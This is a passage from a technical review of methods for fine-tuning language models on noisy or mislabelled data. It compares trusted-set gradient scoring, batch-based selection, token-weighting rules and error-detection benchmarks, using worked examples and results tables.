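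GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The results show that several trusted-set methods can prevent most of the damage, but we can't use them to rank methods with similar accuracies. Zhang and colleagues don't report precision or recall for the corrupted solutions, so it is unclear how well the scores identified them.

They acknowledge that the method needs a good trusted set, and that a noisy or unrepresentative one could harm performance on new data even when the results look strong. They tested only fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new training answers, and scoring each new batch would be slow.

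### A batch as its own trusted set

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, do without trusted examples. Their method, LOOM, draws a batch of 128 examples and compares each one with the other 127. If $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$, rescaled in the way the optimiser does it, LOOM computes

$$c_j=\frac{1}{127}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j .$$

The score $c_j$ is the gradient dot product from TracIn and GREATS, with the rest of the batch in place of the trusted set. It is positive if a training step on the other examples would also lower the loss on example $j$. Since the batch is a random sample, $c_j$ is an unbiased estimate of the dot product between the example's gradient and the average gradient over all the training data.

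Example $j$ must be left out of its own comparison. Earlier methods compared each example with the average of the whole batch, which adds $g_j\cdot g_j$ to the sum. Pruthi and colleagues used this term, the self-influence, to find wrong labels, so a large value should lower an example's score rather than raise it. Suppose an ordinary example has a self-influence of 5 and an average dot product of 0.5 with the others, while a mislabelled one has 200 and −0.2. With the self-influence included, the ordinary example scores 0.54 and the mislabelled one 1.36. Without it, they score 0.5 and −0.2.

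LOOM then chooses and weights 64 examples so that their combined gradient is as close as possible to the estimated average. In a simplified model where each gradient is a shared signal plus random noise, the best weight is proportional to $a_j/v_j$, where $a_j$ is the strength of the signal in example $j$ and $v_j$ is the variance of its noise. An example with the same signal strength as another but four times the noise variance gets a quarter of the weight.

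Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and code. To simulate errors, they replaced the answers to 20% or 40% of the training examples with answers from other examples in the same task. In multiple-choice tasks, some of the replacements would still be right by chance. GREATS used five clean, trusted examples per task. GradMatch is one of the earlier methods that include the self-influence term. The table gives average accuracy on clean test sets.

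| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Corrupted share of kept examples, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 54.2% | 51.1% | 47.4% | 20.0% |
| GradMatch | 53.7% | 50.2% | 46.3% | 27.5% |
| GREATS | 54.6% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 9.8% |
| LOOM | 56.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 3.6% |

At 20% corruption, an average batch contains about 26 corrupted examples. LOOM keeps about two of them and GREATS about six. At 40%, LOOM's accuracy is 3.2 points higher than GREATS's, but it was already 1.9 points higher on uncorrupted data, so greater resistance to errors explains only 1.3 points of the lead.

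The shares of corrupted examples that Chen and colleagues report may be unreliable. For a rule that keeps the 64 examples with the highest losses, they report that 43.6% of the kept examples are corrupted. Even if the rule kept every corrupted example, these would make up only 40% of the 64 on average, so the figure cannot be right as described.

Chen and colleagues attribute LOOM's lead over GREATS partly to the size of the reference. LOOM averages 127 gradients and GREATS only five, so random variation in the average is about five times as large for GREATS. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because OPUS, another method in the comparison, used 256 held-out examples and reached only 54.9% on uncorrupted data. LOOM's unequal weights also help, since its accuracy fell by 0.7 points without them.

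### Why GREATS wins on TydiQA

In these experiments, the training and test data came from the same task or closely related ones, so training on an average batch moved the model roughly in the right direction. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a mixed pool of instructions, mostly in English, and tested them on three benchmarks. One of these, TydiQA, has questions in many languages, and GREATS had one trusted example for each language. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

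| Method | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 64.1 | 56.3 | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| GREATS | 65.3 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| LOOM | 65.9 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| LOOM with trusted examples | 66.2 | 61.0 | 65.1 | 64.1 |

GREATS did better on TydiQA because its trusted examples contained information about the target languages that a mostly English batch lacked. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B, where GREATS scored 60.2 and LOOM scored 58.4. The combined method in the last row averages the two references and had the highest scores on both models.

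A similar problem arose when Chen and colleagues pooled their four original training sets. GSM8K made up only 5.3% of the pool, so the average gradient carried little information about mathematics. Training with LOOM gave 54.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 55.1% for training on every example. Comparing each example only with others from its own source raised LOOM's accuracy to 57.9%. This change requires knowing each example's source and would not help with a rare kind of example within one source.

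### When the reference contains errors

Zhang and colleagues warn about noisy trusted sets but do not test one, and Chen and colleagues used only clean trusted examples in their corruption experiments. The formulas still suggest what would happen if the trusted set were noisy.

Take a group of similar inputs in a task with two classes. The model gives the right label a probability $p$, and a share $\rho$ of the group's labels in the reference are wrong. As with the one-star review at the start, each label pushes the output by the difference between the prediction and the target. Right labels push towards the right class by $1-p$, and wrong labels push away from it by $p$. The average push is

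$$(1-\rho)(1-p)-\rho p=1-\rho-p .$$

A gradient-based method gives more weight to training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the trusted set's gradient. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, the method favours correctly labelled examples only until the model gives the correct labels a probability of 0.95, after which it favours mislabelled ones. A small share of errors can therefore matter late in training. With many classes, the gradients from randomly wrong labels point in different directions and partly cancel out.

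The effect is much worse if the trusted set shares the training data's errors. Suppose the rule that marks every review containing "pleasant" as positive labelled both sets. For a review calling a film "anything but pleasant", learning from the trusted set might raise the probability of "positive" from 0.3 to 0.8. The wrong label would then have a holdout-loss score of 0.98, and the right label −1.25. As with TweetNLP, test labels with the same errors would hide the problem.

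LOOM is vulnerable to shared errors even if the developer makes no mistake, because its reference is the noisy data itself. If 70% of the labels in a group are wrong in the same way and the model is undecided, with $p=0.5$, the average push is −0.2. LOOM would then favour the wrong labels, and training would make the model more confident in them. This can happen even if only 10% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, because most of the labels in one group can still be wrong.

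Chen and colleagues swapped answers at random, so they did not test errors shared across examples. They note that near-copies of an example act as part of its own reference, so several copies of one wrong answer would support each other. A clean trusted set would protect against shared errors, but only if it includes some of the affected inputs.

Small trusted sets often miss uncommon kinds of input. If a kind of input makes up 5% of the data, a random sample of 16 examples has a 44% chance of containing none of it, and a sample of five has a 77% chance. The trusted set then provides little evidence about correct examples of that kind, and, as with rare classes, the training data contains few of them too.

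LOOM can also reject correct examples just because they differ from the rest of the batch. Chen and colleagues read the 500 examples with the lowest weights in one training run on general knowledge questions. In 31% the answer did not fit the question or the options, and 19% were cut off or malformed. Another 17% were in the wrong format and 14% were near-copies of other examples in the batch. The remaining 19% were correct and well formed.

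### Scores that favour some tasks

Even a clean trusted set can mislead if it covers several tasks. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that influence scores can be far larger for some tasks than for others. The researchers used LESS to select from a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, with equal numbers of trusted examples from seven benchmarks. LESS computes each training example's average influence on each benchmark and ranks the example by its highest average.

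The training examples had much higher influence scores for MMLU, a general knowledge test, than for BBH, although the training data was less relevant to MMLU. LESS therefore chose many examples for their influence on MMLU, but this did not improve MMLU accuracy. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after training on 10% of the data. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Selection | MMLU | BBH | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
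|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 44.9 |
| LESS | 64.7 | 62.0 | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| BIDS | 64.9 | 65.1 | 23.4 | 46.0 |

Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, first puts the scores on a common scale. For each trusted example, it subtracts the average influence of all the training examples and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one training example has an influence of 0.0010 on an MMLU question where the average is 0.0009, and another has an influence of 0.0003 on a BBH question where the average is 0.0001. If the standard deviation is 0.0001 for both questions, the first example has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher rescaled score, 2 against 1. BIDS then selects training examples one at a time, each time picking the one that offers the largest improvement on any single trusted example over those already selected.

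Dai and colleagues did not add wrong labels, but the same bias would affect the detection of such labels. With one cut-off for all tasks, a correct example for a low-influence task could score below it, while a wrong example that happens to help a high-influence task could score above it. Answer length can also distort scores. Jain and colleagues found that their scores favoured short answers, so they sorted the examples into ten groups by length and selected equally from each.

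### Training on the trusted set instead

If a developer has 1,000 correct examples, fine-tuning on them might work better than using them to judge other data. Zhu, Shen and colleagues raised this objection in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), a study of methods that learn from automatically produced labels. These methods relied on clean validation examples, and most of the methods' advantage disappeared when the researchers trained on those examples directly, even with only five per class.

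Zhang and colleagues ran this check on Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions and answers from the web. The 3,000 trusted examples and the test questions were all about sport, while the rest of the training data covered other topics. The table gives perplexity, a loss-based measure where lower is better, on the test answers.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All data including the trusted set, equal weights | 16.71 | 13.04 |
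| Trusted set only | 12.40 | 11.92 |
| Other data only, in-context weights | 14.05 | 13.29 |
| Other data only, RHO-Loss weights | 12.08 | 12.94 |
| All data including the trusted set, in-context weights | 11.23 | 10.30 |

Training on the trusted set alone worked better for both models than using it only to compute in-context weights. RHO-Loss did slightly better than the trusted set alone with Llama but worse with Qwen. Using the trusted examples both to compute the weights and as training data worked best, which suggests that the other data also helped. Training on the trusted set alone still gave about four-fifths of that method's improvement over equal weights for Llama, and about two-fifths for Qwen.

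The experiment concerns topics rather than wrong answers, which favours the trusted set because most of the other examples were about something else. In a single-task dataset with 20% wrong labels, the correctly labelled 80% would be more useful. GSM8K would have been a better test, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model trained only on the 1,000 trusted problems. Training on the 5% of the corrupted data they selected as best, a few hundred solutions, raised Llama's accuracy from 75.3% to 78.9%, so the 1,000 trusted solutions could plausibly have done as well.

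Jain and colleagues also leave out the comparison with training on the trusted set. They used 1,024 trusted examples to select between 1,024 and 8,192 others, and compared the results with random selection, LESS and a rule that picks uncertain examples. Training on the trusted set was an obvious alternative, since it was as large as the smallest selection. The comparison matters less for GREATS with five trusted examples, which are probably too few to teach a model much. For RHO-Loss it takes almost no extra work, because the reference model has already been trained on the trusted set and the developer only has to test it.

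## Using the model's own confidence to weight tokens

A developer without trusted examples can use the model's own predictions to weight each token of a training answer separately, as several recent methods do. Weighting tokens separately suits long answers, where a single wrong step barely changes the average loss.

### Why unlikely tokens dominate training

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of a training answer, given the question and the tokens before it. With a weight $w_t$ on each token, the loss on an answer of $T$ tokens is

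$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\log p_t .$$

Each training step raises the target token's logit in proportion to $w_t(1-p_t)$. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight $w_t$ to 1, so the increase is largest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the worked solution about pens, the mistaken "six" has a probability of 0.01, so $1-p_t$ is 0.99, compared with 0.1 for each of the other nineteen tokens. The mistaken token therefore accounts for about a third of the total across all twenty.

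### Three weighting rules

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which uses the probability itself as the weight:

$$w_t=p_t .$$

Training treats this weight as a constant, so the push becomes $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is largest when $p_t = 0.5$. Wu and colleagues derive the rule by rewriting fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from rewards. In that form, each matching answer carries a factor of $1/p$. They blame this factor for unstable training and multiply by $p$ to remove it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that the factor already cancels on average, because the model generates the matching token only with probability $p$. The push in ordinary fine-tuning never exceeds 1.

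Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, use a cut-off $\tau$ instead:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } p_t>\tau,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT), use the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. If $q_1,\dots,q_{20}$ are the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, the weight is

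$$w_t=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{20} q_k\log q_k}{\log 20}.$$

This is 0 when the model is certain of one token and 1 when it finds all 20 equally likely.

Suppose the model gives "six" a probability of 0.01 in the pens solution and "eight" the remaining 0.99. DFT gives "six" a weight of 0.01, ProFit with a cut-off of 0.1 gives it 0, and EAFT gives it 0.02. All three rules remove all or nearly all of the mistake's influence.

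### An error and a new fact with the same probability

Suppose another training answer correctly names the birthplace of an obscure painter. The model doesn't know the painter, so it gives the right town a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among nineteen other towns. DFT and ProFit treat this token exactly as they treat "six", even though the developer wants the model to learn it.

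Some unlikely tokens are replaceable wording rather than errors or new knowledge. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, sort the tokens of several answers into core reasoning and replaceable wording. Core tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most of the unlikely tokens were replaceable wording. ProFit relies on this pattern, which they expect mainly in tasks that depend on logic, such as mathematics.

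Entropy separates "six" from the birthplace because the model is confident in one case and unsure in the other. It fails on two more invented tokens, a wrong birthplace for the same painter and the new name of a city that the model knows only by its old name.

| Token in the training answer | Model's prediction | DFT | ProFit | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product, "six" | 99% on "eight" | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
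| Right birthplace | Spread over 20 towns | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Wrong birthplace | Spread over 20 towns | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Right new city name | 99% on the old name | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Entropy depends only on the model's prediction at a position, not on which token the training answer contains there. EAFT therefore gives a wrong birthplace the same weight as a right one, and it suppresses the correction of an outdated belief as strongly as an arithmetic mistake. Diao and colleagues use the term "confident conflict" for an unlikely token at a low-entropy position. They illustrate it with a picture of a ball labelled "truncated icosahedron", a label that is unusual but not wrong.

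If the pretrained model has learned a common misconception, it assigns a high probability to training answers that repeat it, so DFT and ProFit give those wrong answers almost full weight.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat confident conflicts. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) regard them as serious model failures that training should correct. Their method, RankTuner, compares the target token's position in the model's ranking with the position expected from the spread of its predictions. "Six" ranks second when its expected position is about 1, and the correct birthplace ranks twentieth when its expected position is about 10. RankTuner's formula gives "six" about five times as much weight as the birthplace, whereas EAFT gives it about a fiftieth as much. The better choice depends on whether the data or the model is wrong, which can't be determined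 from probability or entropy.

### Weights from the pretrained model

DFT, ProFit and EAFT all recompute their weights as the model changes. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) show in *PriFT* that this can reinforce the model's initial preferences. They trained Llama 2 7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked the probabilities of tokens in 64 other examples, grouped by their probability before training. Probabilities in the groups that started highest soon approached 1, while those in the lowest group fell towards 0. The model learns little from a token with a low weight, so the weight stays low or falls further.

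PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The first version, PriFT-prob, uses DFT's rule with the frozen model's probability. The second, PriFT-mass, adds up the frozen model's probability for every token no more likely than the target, and trains on the target only if the sum is at least 0.5. If a medical term has a probability of 0.2 but is the most likely token, PriFT-prob gives it a weight of 0.2 and PriFT-mass gives it a weight of 1. PriFT needs one extra pass through the data before training, which adds about 17% to the computation for two epochs of training.

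The frozen copy that supplies the token weights has to be the original model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy on as few as 2,000 examples before using it to weight tokens, the model trained with those weights was clearly worse.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, fine-tuned on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers to each problem.

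| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| EAFT | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT raised average accuracy by 12 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but the number of problems solved in at least one attempt fell slightly. Part of the accuracy gain may come from concentrating probability on the tokens the model already finds most likely. At the sampling temperature of 1 used here, this reduces random slips even if the model has learned no new mathematics. PriFT improved both measures, so this explanation cannot account for its whole gain. However, PriFT still does not distinguish errors from new facts. PriFT-prob would give both "six" and the correct birthplace a weight of 0.01, and PriFT-mass would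 drop both.

EAFT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment. Diao and colleagues, however, found that it beat DFT on mathematics with all three models they tested. On Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 66.5%, EAFT 65.5% and DFT 55.3%. The training data may explain the difference, because Diao and colleagues used answers written by a larger Qwen model. When Wang and colleagues switched to solutions from a model in the same family as the one they were fine-tuning, DFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 12.4 points to 3.5.

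EAFT is mainly meant to prevent fine-tuning from damaging a model's other abilities, and it reduced this damage in Qwen2.5-32B. The model averaged 84.8% on three general benchmarks before training, 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83.7% after EAFT.

### Familiar tasks and new knowledge

If low-probability tokens carry the new knowledge, DFT should do worse on tasks that require the model to learn new facts. The first three rows below come from Wu and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues. Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people asked a search engine.

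| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Natural Questions | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Medical questions, Llama 2 7B | 31.4% | 33.5% | 31.6% |

On Natural Questions, DFT left the model slightly worse than before training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method reinforces the model's existing beliefs, and they recommend ordinary fine-tuning for teaching facts. But a low starting score doesn't always mean knowledge is missing. Llama 3.1 8B solved almost none of the mathematics problems at first and still gained more from DFT than from ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it mainly had to learn how to set out an answer.

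ProFit shows a weaker version of the same pattern. It raised Qwen3-4B's average over five benchmarks from 41.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.3%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 26.7% to 27.0%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy declined slightly as the cut-off rose. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the cut-off removed rare names and terms.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of unlikely tokens more directly on medical questions. Training only on the half of the tokens that the model found most likely as it was being fine-tuned gave 27.3% accuracy, while using only the other half gave 33.8%, about the same as the 33.4% from using every token. On reasoning tasks, however, Liu and colleagues had found that training only on unlikely tokens was always worse than training on all of them.

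Weighting can still help on medical questions. With 100,000 training examples, PriFT-prob reached 38.1% and PriFT-mass 42.0%, compared with 33.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. PriFT-mass gained 15.7 points on medical questions from MMLU but only 4.1 on test questions from the same source as the training data. Much of the improvement may come from better use of what the model already knew, since learning more facts from the training set would probably have helped more on the questions from the same source.

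Yu and colleagues designed RankTuner to weight tokens differently depending on the task. For mathematics, they multiply each token's weight by its probability, as in DFT, because they expect useful tokens to have high probability. For most other tasks, they leave this factor out. The developer therefore has to judge in advance how much the model has already learned.

### Reversing what the model has learned

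None of these rules uses a negative weight. They can weaken the push towards "six", but they cannot turn it into a push away from it. Li and colleagues try to correct the model afterwards instead. Their method, SCALE, first trains a low-rank adapter in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains small gates that multiply the adapter's effect at each token and in each part of the network:

$$\text{output}=Wh+\lambda\,\Delta W h .$$

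Here $h$ is the input to that part, $W$ holds the original weights and $\Delta W$ is the change learned in fine-tuning. A gate value $\lambda$ of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 strengthens it. The gates are trained only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, using 20,000 of the training examples.

Lower entropy helps only if the model already favours the right answer. With two possible answers, let $p$ be the probability of the right one and $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its lead. A small change in $p$ changes the entropy $H$ by

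$$dH=-m\,dp .$$

If "eight" has a probability of 0.8, lowering the entropy increases its lead, but if fine-tuning has made "six" the more likely answer, it strengthens the mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not identify correct answers.

After training on NuminaMath-CoT, the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Ordinary adapter | DFT | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
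| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5% | 32.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9% | 37.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.0% | 34.7% | 36.6% |

SCALE's figures are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges of gate values and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. They repeated the experiment on the smallest model with three random seeds and again got 37.8%, against 32.3% for DFT, but they used the range that had already scored best on those benchmarks.

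Setting all negative gate values to zero at test time, which removes the reversal, cut the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics from 37.1% to 20.1%. In one code-generation test, the same change raised the 7B model's accuracy from 49.8% to 52.6%. These tests do not show whether the reversed changes came from faulty training answers. When the gates were trained to predict the training answers instead of to lower entropy, accuracy on mathematics was only 16.2%. As with DFT, part of SCALE's gain may come from making the model more confident, and Li and colleagues do not report how many problems the model solved at least once.

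### Benchmark gains and inserted errors

Only one of the six papers inserts known errors.

| Study | Training data | Known errors inserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (DFT) | Mathematics, code, image-based reasoning, factual questions | No |
| Liu and colleagues (ProFit) | 2,000 highly rated instructions | No |
| Diao and colleagues (EAFT) | Mainly 19,000 correctly answered problems | No |
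| Wang and colleagues (PriFT) | Mathematics, code, medical questions | No |
| Li and colleagues (SCALE) | Mathematics, code | No |
| Yu and colleagues (RankTuner) | Mathematics, code | Yes, in a separate test of the scores |

The first five report only benchmark results, which cannot show that a method found errors. This is especially clear from Diao and colleagues' data, where ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities. The training answers had been selected for being correct, so the benefit did not depend on finding wrong answers.

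Yu and colleagues took 1,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT and inserted an irrelevant sentence into the middle of 100 of them. For example, they put a sentence about aerobic exercise in a proof about logarithms. They ranked all the tokens by three scores, and separately ranked one passage from each solution. This passage was the inserted sentence if there was one, and otherwise text of similar length from the middle of the solution.

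| Score | Inserted tokens in the top 10% | Inserted sentences in the top 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 55% | 77 |
| Low probability | 40% | 77 |
| RankTuner | 26% | 9 |

Yu and colleagues want low numbers because RankTuner gives high-scoring tokens more weight, but a developer looking for errors wants high ones. For that purpose, both simple scores did far better than chance, which would put 10% of the inserted tokens and 10 of the sentences at the top. However, only about 3% of the tokens flagged for low probability were inserted ones, and the passage test assumes that the developer already knows where to look.

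The result also suggests that EAFT would give more weight to irrelevant text, since the weight it assigns rises with entropy, while DFT would give it less. A wrong step such as "six" differs because the model is confident there and the entropy is low. Yu and colleagues did not insert wrong steps or train a model on the corrupted solutions.

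## Wrong responses in instruction data and the choice of test tasks

Instruction data pairs requests with written replies, and most requests have many acceptable replies. For example, there are many good ways to sort ten fruits into three categories. A reply to which the model assigns low probability may be wrong, or it may just use a different grouping or wording from the one the model would generate. Reply length also affects the loss. The total loss grows with every token, while averaging over tokens reduces the effect of a single mistake, as in the solution about pens.

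Replies can also be partly wrong. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, corrupted step-by-step solutions to problems that an algorithm can solve. They either changed parts of a finished solution or introduced errors while computing it, so that later steps built on those errors. Fine-tuned models tolerated high levels of isolated errors but struggled with lower levels of errors that carried into later steps, as the mistaken "six" does in the pens solution.

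### Errors in three instruction datasets

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, built the first benchmark for detecting errors in instruction data. It covers three datasets:

- **P3** turns existing language datasets into instructions with hand-written templates. The researchers corrected the errors they found in it, then added similar ones to 20 tasks. They emptied every reply in five tasks. In the other tasks they changed about half the examples, by using a weak model's reply, cutting the prompt in half or swapping in another example's reply.
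- **Super-Natural Instructions (SNI)** also consists of converted datasets. The researchers compared each task before and after its final peer review. Replies had changed in 455 tasks, and in 17 of these the annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error.
- **Alpaca** has 52,000 instructions and replies written by an OpenAI language model. Volunteers later corrected many of them. The researchers paired 300 of the original examples with similar ones from the corrected version and judged, without knowing which was which, whether one was clearly better.

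The three annotators discussed each case until they agreed, because even experts missed important details and changed their minds. Their guidelines required them to treat doubtful pairs as equal, so the benchmark mainly contains clear errors. It has 12,237 faulty examples from P3, 585 from SNI and 146 from Alpaca.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sort the errors into six types: incorrect output, factual or arithmetic mistakes, stray technical text, requests with missing information, requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, and broken formatting. One Alpaca reply gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. Another request is for a tweet about an article that is not included, and the reply is a tweet announcing the rescue of 63 bears. The tweet is fluent, so its wording alone would not reveal the problem.

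### Four scores and four model sizes

Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained T5 language models of four sizes and computed four scores from the probabilities of the tokens in each reply, averaged over ten epochs. The table shows these scores for the two solutions from the pens example, a wrong one with a single very unlikely token and a correct one in unusual wording. The margin is calculated as if one rival token had all the remaining probability.

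| Score | Wrong solution | Right solution, unusual wording | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.39 | 1.43 | Right solution |
| Average probability | 0.86 | 0.70 | Right solution |
| Lowest probability | 0.01 | 0.70 | Wrong solution |
| Average margin (AUM) | 0.71 | 0.40 | Right solution |

Only the lowest token probability identifies the mistake, but it would also flag a correct reply that contains one unexpected name. Longer replies are more likely to contain such a token. Replies average nine words in P3 and 44 in Alpaca. If each token of a correct reply has a 2% chance of being very unlikely, 17% of nine-token replies would contain at least one such token, compared with 59% of 44-token replies.

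Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of tested examples that are errors. The table shows the two best scores by number of model parameters.

| Dataset and score | Random | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, average probability | 50.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 66.0 |
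| P3, perplexity | 50.0 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 61.3 |
| SNI, average probability | 34.9 | 30.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 38.9 |
| SNI, perplexity | 34.9 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Alpaca, average probability | 45.1 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Alpaca, perplexity | 45.1 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 53.1 |

Average probability did best overall and was the only score to beat chance on SNI, though with the smallest model all four scores did worse than chance on that dataset. On Alpaca, perplexity did better than average probability with the two middle sizes. The best model size ranged from 60 million parameters on P3 and Alpaca to 770 million on SNI, and a developer cannot choose it this way without already knowing which examples are wrong. With the 220-million model, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend as a starting point, average probability beat chance by 32 points on the artificial errors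 in P3 but by only about 7 on the real errors in each of the other datasets.

The type of error also mattered. On P3, average probability scored 89.4 for faulty replies but only 68.0 for shortened prompts. Alpaca's results by type are less reliable because the counts are small, with only 14 factual errors, for example.

Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues report in *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* that detectors designed for models like BERT do not transfer directly to models that write text one token at a time, because the two learn differently.

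### When the test leaves out the faulty tasks

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether correcting the errors improves a model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 117 SNI tasks, including the 17 faulty ones, so about 8% of the examples contained errors. It scored 35.7% on held-out tasks using RougeL, a measure of overlap with reference answers, while a model trained on corrected examples scored 35.9%.

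This result suggests that the errors did little harm to other tasks. It provides less evidence about the 17 faulty tasks themselves, because the researchers removed every training task from the test set. They did notice that the model sometimes answered a task correctly even though the reply it was trained on was wrong.

Another model, T0, did learn an error completely. In its training data, P3, every reply to one template asking whether two questions mean the same thing was empty. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used that template, T0 always replied with an empty string. An average score over many tasks would hardly show this failure.

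### RobustFT

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, use the model being fine-tuned to find and replace wrong replies. Their method, RobustFT, has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker compares both answers with the training reply. If they are consistent, the example goes into a clean set, and otherwise into a suspect set.
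3. For each suspect example, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in its prompt. A reviewer, also a language model, combines this answer with the reasoned one to produce a new reply.
4. RobustFT keeps the half of the new replies with the lowest average loss, based on the answers from step 3, and trains on these and the clean set.

Suppose 1,000 questions have four options each, 30% of the labels are random errors, and the model gives the same answer both times, which is right for 65% of the questions. If the checker requires full agreement, it accepts 455 of the 700 right labels and about 35 of the 300 wrong ones, which reduces the noise rate in the clean set to 7%. At 70% noise, it accepts 195 right labels and 82 wrong ones, so the clean set has a noise rate of 30%. The model's replies then make up more than half of the final training set.

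RobustFT's reliance on the model's own replies may explain why its results change so little with the noise rate. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.2% on MMLU at 30% noise and 67.6% at 70%. Because of this reliance, RobustFT will probably also put a correct reply in the suspect set if the reply contains a fact the model doesn't know.

Luo and colleagues tested noise rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, but they do not explain in their main text how they made the wrong replies. Some results look like what random flips would produce. At 70% noise, plain training scored 32.8% on PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and 34.9% on FPB (the sentiment of financial news), both of which have three possible answers. Random flips at that rate would make the right answer slightly less common than each wrong one, so accuracy near one third is plausible.

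The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B at 50% noise, with averages calculated from the task scores. ARC contains school science questions, and DROP tests reading and arithmetic. SelfLabel trains on the model's own labels.

| Training | MMLU | ARC | PubMedQA | DROP | FPB | Average | Average without FPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
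| Plain training | 47.5 | 61.7 | 36.7 | 78.6 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| SelfLabel | 64.7 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| NoiseAL | 65.5 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| RobustFT | 68.0 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 88.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.2 |

RobustFT has the best average with or without FPB, but the other rankings depend on whether FPB is included. SelfLabel and NoiseAL have higher averages than the model that was not fine-tuned when all five tasks are counted, but slightly lower ones when FPB is left out.

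The measured effect of noisy data also depends on the test task. At 30% noise, plain training lowered the MMLU score from 65.3% to 59.5% but raised the FPB score from 75.5% to 79.7%. The model may have needed to learn how FPB's annotators define positive and negative news, and 70% correct labels may have been enough for that.

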